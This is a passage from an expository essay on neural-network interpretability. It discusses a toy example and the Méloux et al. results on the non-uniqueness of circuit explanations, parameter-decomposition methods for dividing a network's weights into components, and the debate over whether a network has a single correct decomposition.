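Interventions don't always narrow the possible explanations to one either. For example, suppose a tiny network has two inputs, A and B, each 0 or 1, and should output 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. It has two neurons, P and Q. P adds the inputs. Q adds them, subtracts 0.5 and turns negative results into zero. The output is 3P − 4Q.

| Inputs | P | Q | Output |
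|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One of them 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

One researcher might label P "at least one input is 1" and Q "both inputs are 1". Another might swap the labels. Each label fits its neuron's activations, given a suitable threshold between high and low, and in both accounts the network computes "at least one, but not both". Nobody could tell from recordings of the neurons which researcher was right.

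Suppose one input is 1 and the other is 0, and we replace Q's activation with 0, its value when both inputs are 0. The output rises from 1 to 3, which is still a "yes". The first researcher expects a "yes", because Q's label was false before the change and is still false. The second expects a "no", because the change should have made "at least one input is 1" false. So in this network, an intervention can distinguish the two accounts.

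Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a slightly larger network on this task, with two layers of three neurons. It was small enough to list every possible circuit, meaning every set of neurons and connections that leads from the inputs to the output. They ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 of them performed the task perfectly. They then looked for ways to label the neurons in each circuit as logical steps, such as "and" or "or", that fitted the activations, and found an average of about 536 labelings per circuit.

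They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two procedures for the task and searching for places where the network might carry them out. A match had to hold under interventions like the one on Q. They still found 159 perfect matches, with some for each procedure.

The median number of labelled circuits grew from 38 to 910,000 as the number of neurons per layer increased from two to five. In a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked. But training one network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four tasks. A language model has to do many tasks with the same weights, which might rule out more explanations than these experiments suggest. However, it is also vastly larger, and nobody can list its circuits.

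"This circuit can do the task by itself" can be true of all 85 circuits, just as either kidney can clean the blood alone. The explanations conflict only when someone claims that one circuit, and not another, is how the intact network performs the task. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter standards, for example that an explanation should account for everything it leaves out. They also ask whether a unique explanation is always necessary. In physics, for instance, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions.

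### Dividing the weights instead

All the dictionaries so far divide up activations. Some researchers think it would be better to divide up the weights, which do the calculating. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, proposed a method called attribution-based parameter decomposition. It treats all of a network's weights as one long list of numbers and looks for several lists, or components, that add up to it. Training adjusts the components towards three aims:

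- Faithful: the components add up to the network's actual weights.
- Minimal: for any one input, as few components as possible are enough to produce the network's output.
- Simple: each component involves as little machinery as possible.

A small example shows why all three are needed. Suppose a layer turns the inputs x and y into two outputs, 3x + y and x + 3y. One can divide it into two components that add up to the original layer. The first gives 2x + 2y for both outputs, and the second gives x − y and y − x. One can remove the second component when x and y are equal, and the first when y is the negative of x, because it then contributes nothing. So if the data contain only these two kinds of input, each input needs only one component.

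Treating the whole layer as a single component would also be faithful and minimal, but less simple, because that component does two jobs. Treating each of the four weights as a component would be faithful and simple, but less minimal, because every input would need all four. The best division also depends on the data. If either x or y were zero in every example, it would be better to put the weights that multiply x in one component and those that multiply y in another.

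Braun and colleagues tested the method on three small networks whose mechanisms they already knew. One was Elhage and colleagues' model of superposition. Another had to calculate more functions than it had neurons, and the third spread such calculations over several layers. In each case the method recovered the mechanisms with small errors, even where a mechanism didn't match any neuron or layer. The method was hard to scale up because each component has as many numbers as the whole network has weights.

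A second version, stochastic parameter decomposition, used much smaller components, each confined to one table of weights. It also trained a function to predict which components an input needs, and checked the predictions by removing random amounts of the others. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, May 2026) presented a third version, from the company Goodfire, which replaces the random removals with the ones most likely to damage the output. This adds a fourth aim, that the network should still work when the unneeded components are removed in *any* combination.

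The new aim helps with duplicates, which ordinary ablation can miss. The method can't count both duplicates as unneeded, because removing both would break the network. But it could presumably count either one as needed and the other as unneeded, and the four aims don't determine which.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied this version to a language model with four layers and 67 million weights. They report that the components are about as easy to interpret as the features found by comparable methods, and that some components span several attention heads. They also used the components to edit by hand how the model predicts emoticons, which is a stronger test than labelling the components because it requires knowing what the weights do.

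They found less splitting than in the methods based on activations, and the example of the coloured shapes suggests why. Suppose the network passes on "blue" with a weight of 1. If there were separate components for blue squares, blue circles and blue triangles, each would need a weight of 1 to work without the other two. Together they would add up to 3, not the network's weight of 1. An autoencoder isn't constrained in this way, because its features don't have to add up to anything in the model. If a network did have separate weights for each combination, the method could still list them separately.

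Because these components split less, the list should depend less on how many a researcher allows. Two runs from different random starts may still find different components, and checking this would take a test like Paulo and Belrose's. The components also reflect assumptions, such as that mechanisms add up and that each input uses only a few of them. Braun and colleagues say that aiming for few components per input ensures "specialised components" with distinct roles, so it is no surprise when the method finds parts with different functions. The search could still fail, because if a network had no specialised parts, no faithful set of simple components would produce its output using only a few at a time.

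### One correct list, several or none

Some researchers believe that a network has one correct decomposition that nobody has found yet. Sharkey and colleagues write of "carving neural networks at their joints", and the search continues in work such as *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026). On this view, failures of sparse autoencoders show flaws in the autoencoders. Absorption supports this view, since the artificial data had a correct list of features and the autoencoder missed it. But this evidence is weak because it comes from cases where researchers built in the correct answer themselves. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that one would first have to accept that such mechanisms exist in non-toy networks.

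If there is one correct list of a network's parts, a feature has a function only if it is on that list. Most current claims about what features are for would then be provisional. The "short" feature in Gemma helps the model name the letter S, but only because it contains a piece of another part. Calling that its function would be like counting a piston and half the camshaft as one part of an engine, and then saying that this part has the function of opening the valves.

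Williams and colleagues reject the assumption that a network has what they call a "One True Decomposition". Biologists study ecosystems, animals, organs, cells and molecules without asking which level is the real one. A brain cell's firing can be a single step in one explanation and, in another, the result of channels opening and closing in the cell's membrane. Williams and colleagues think researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it helps them understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene, and that the best one may depend on whether the goal is to control a model's outputs or detect deception. If so, feature splitting may not be a defect.

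This view fits Cummins's definition of function, which was already relative to an analysis. A claim that a feature has a function would need to name the dictionary as well as the capacity. "Blue" could have a function in one correct analysis and "blue square" in another without conflict, just as a claim about the heart doesn't conflict with one about its cells.

But not every disagreement is a difference in level of description. If a feature labeled "starts with S" is inactive on "short", the label is wrong about "short" at any level. Williams and colleagues distinguish a vehicle, the thing inside the model that carries information, from its content, what the information is about. In that dictionary, the content "starts with S" has several vehicles, and a researcher who uses "feature" for both vehicle and content will easily assume that there is only one vehicle.

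Méloux and colleagues' results are also harder to reconcile with pluralism, because the experiment held both the behaviour and the level of detail fixed. A pluralist can reply that an explanation is good enough if it predicts the network's behaviour and helps people to change it. That is reasonable for an engineer who wants to fix one error, but less reassuring for an auditor, because two explanations that have made the same predictions on every test so far may make different ones for an untested input.

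Some networks, or some of their abilities, may have no useful parts at the scale of neurons and features. Similarly, no piece of a holographic plate stores a particular object. If you cut the plate in half, each half still shows the whole scene, though less sharply. Smith doubts that there is always "some neat, understandable platonic design" behind what a network does. If an ability depends on nearly all the weights at once, a label may accurately describe what activates a feature, but the feature has no function of its own relative to that ability.

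At least some of a network's abilities must depend on parts with their own functions, given the six neurons for words after "an" and the swap from Texas to California. Other abilities might not, but that is as hard to establish as chance was under Mayr's rule, because researchers can always try another way of dividing the network. Parameter decomposition does let them measure progress in the search for such parts. If a network had none, nearly every component would be necessary for nearly every input, but in the 67-million-weight model a small fraction of the components was enough.
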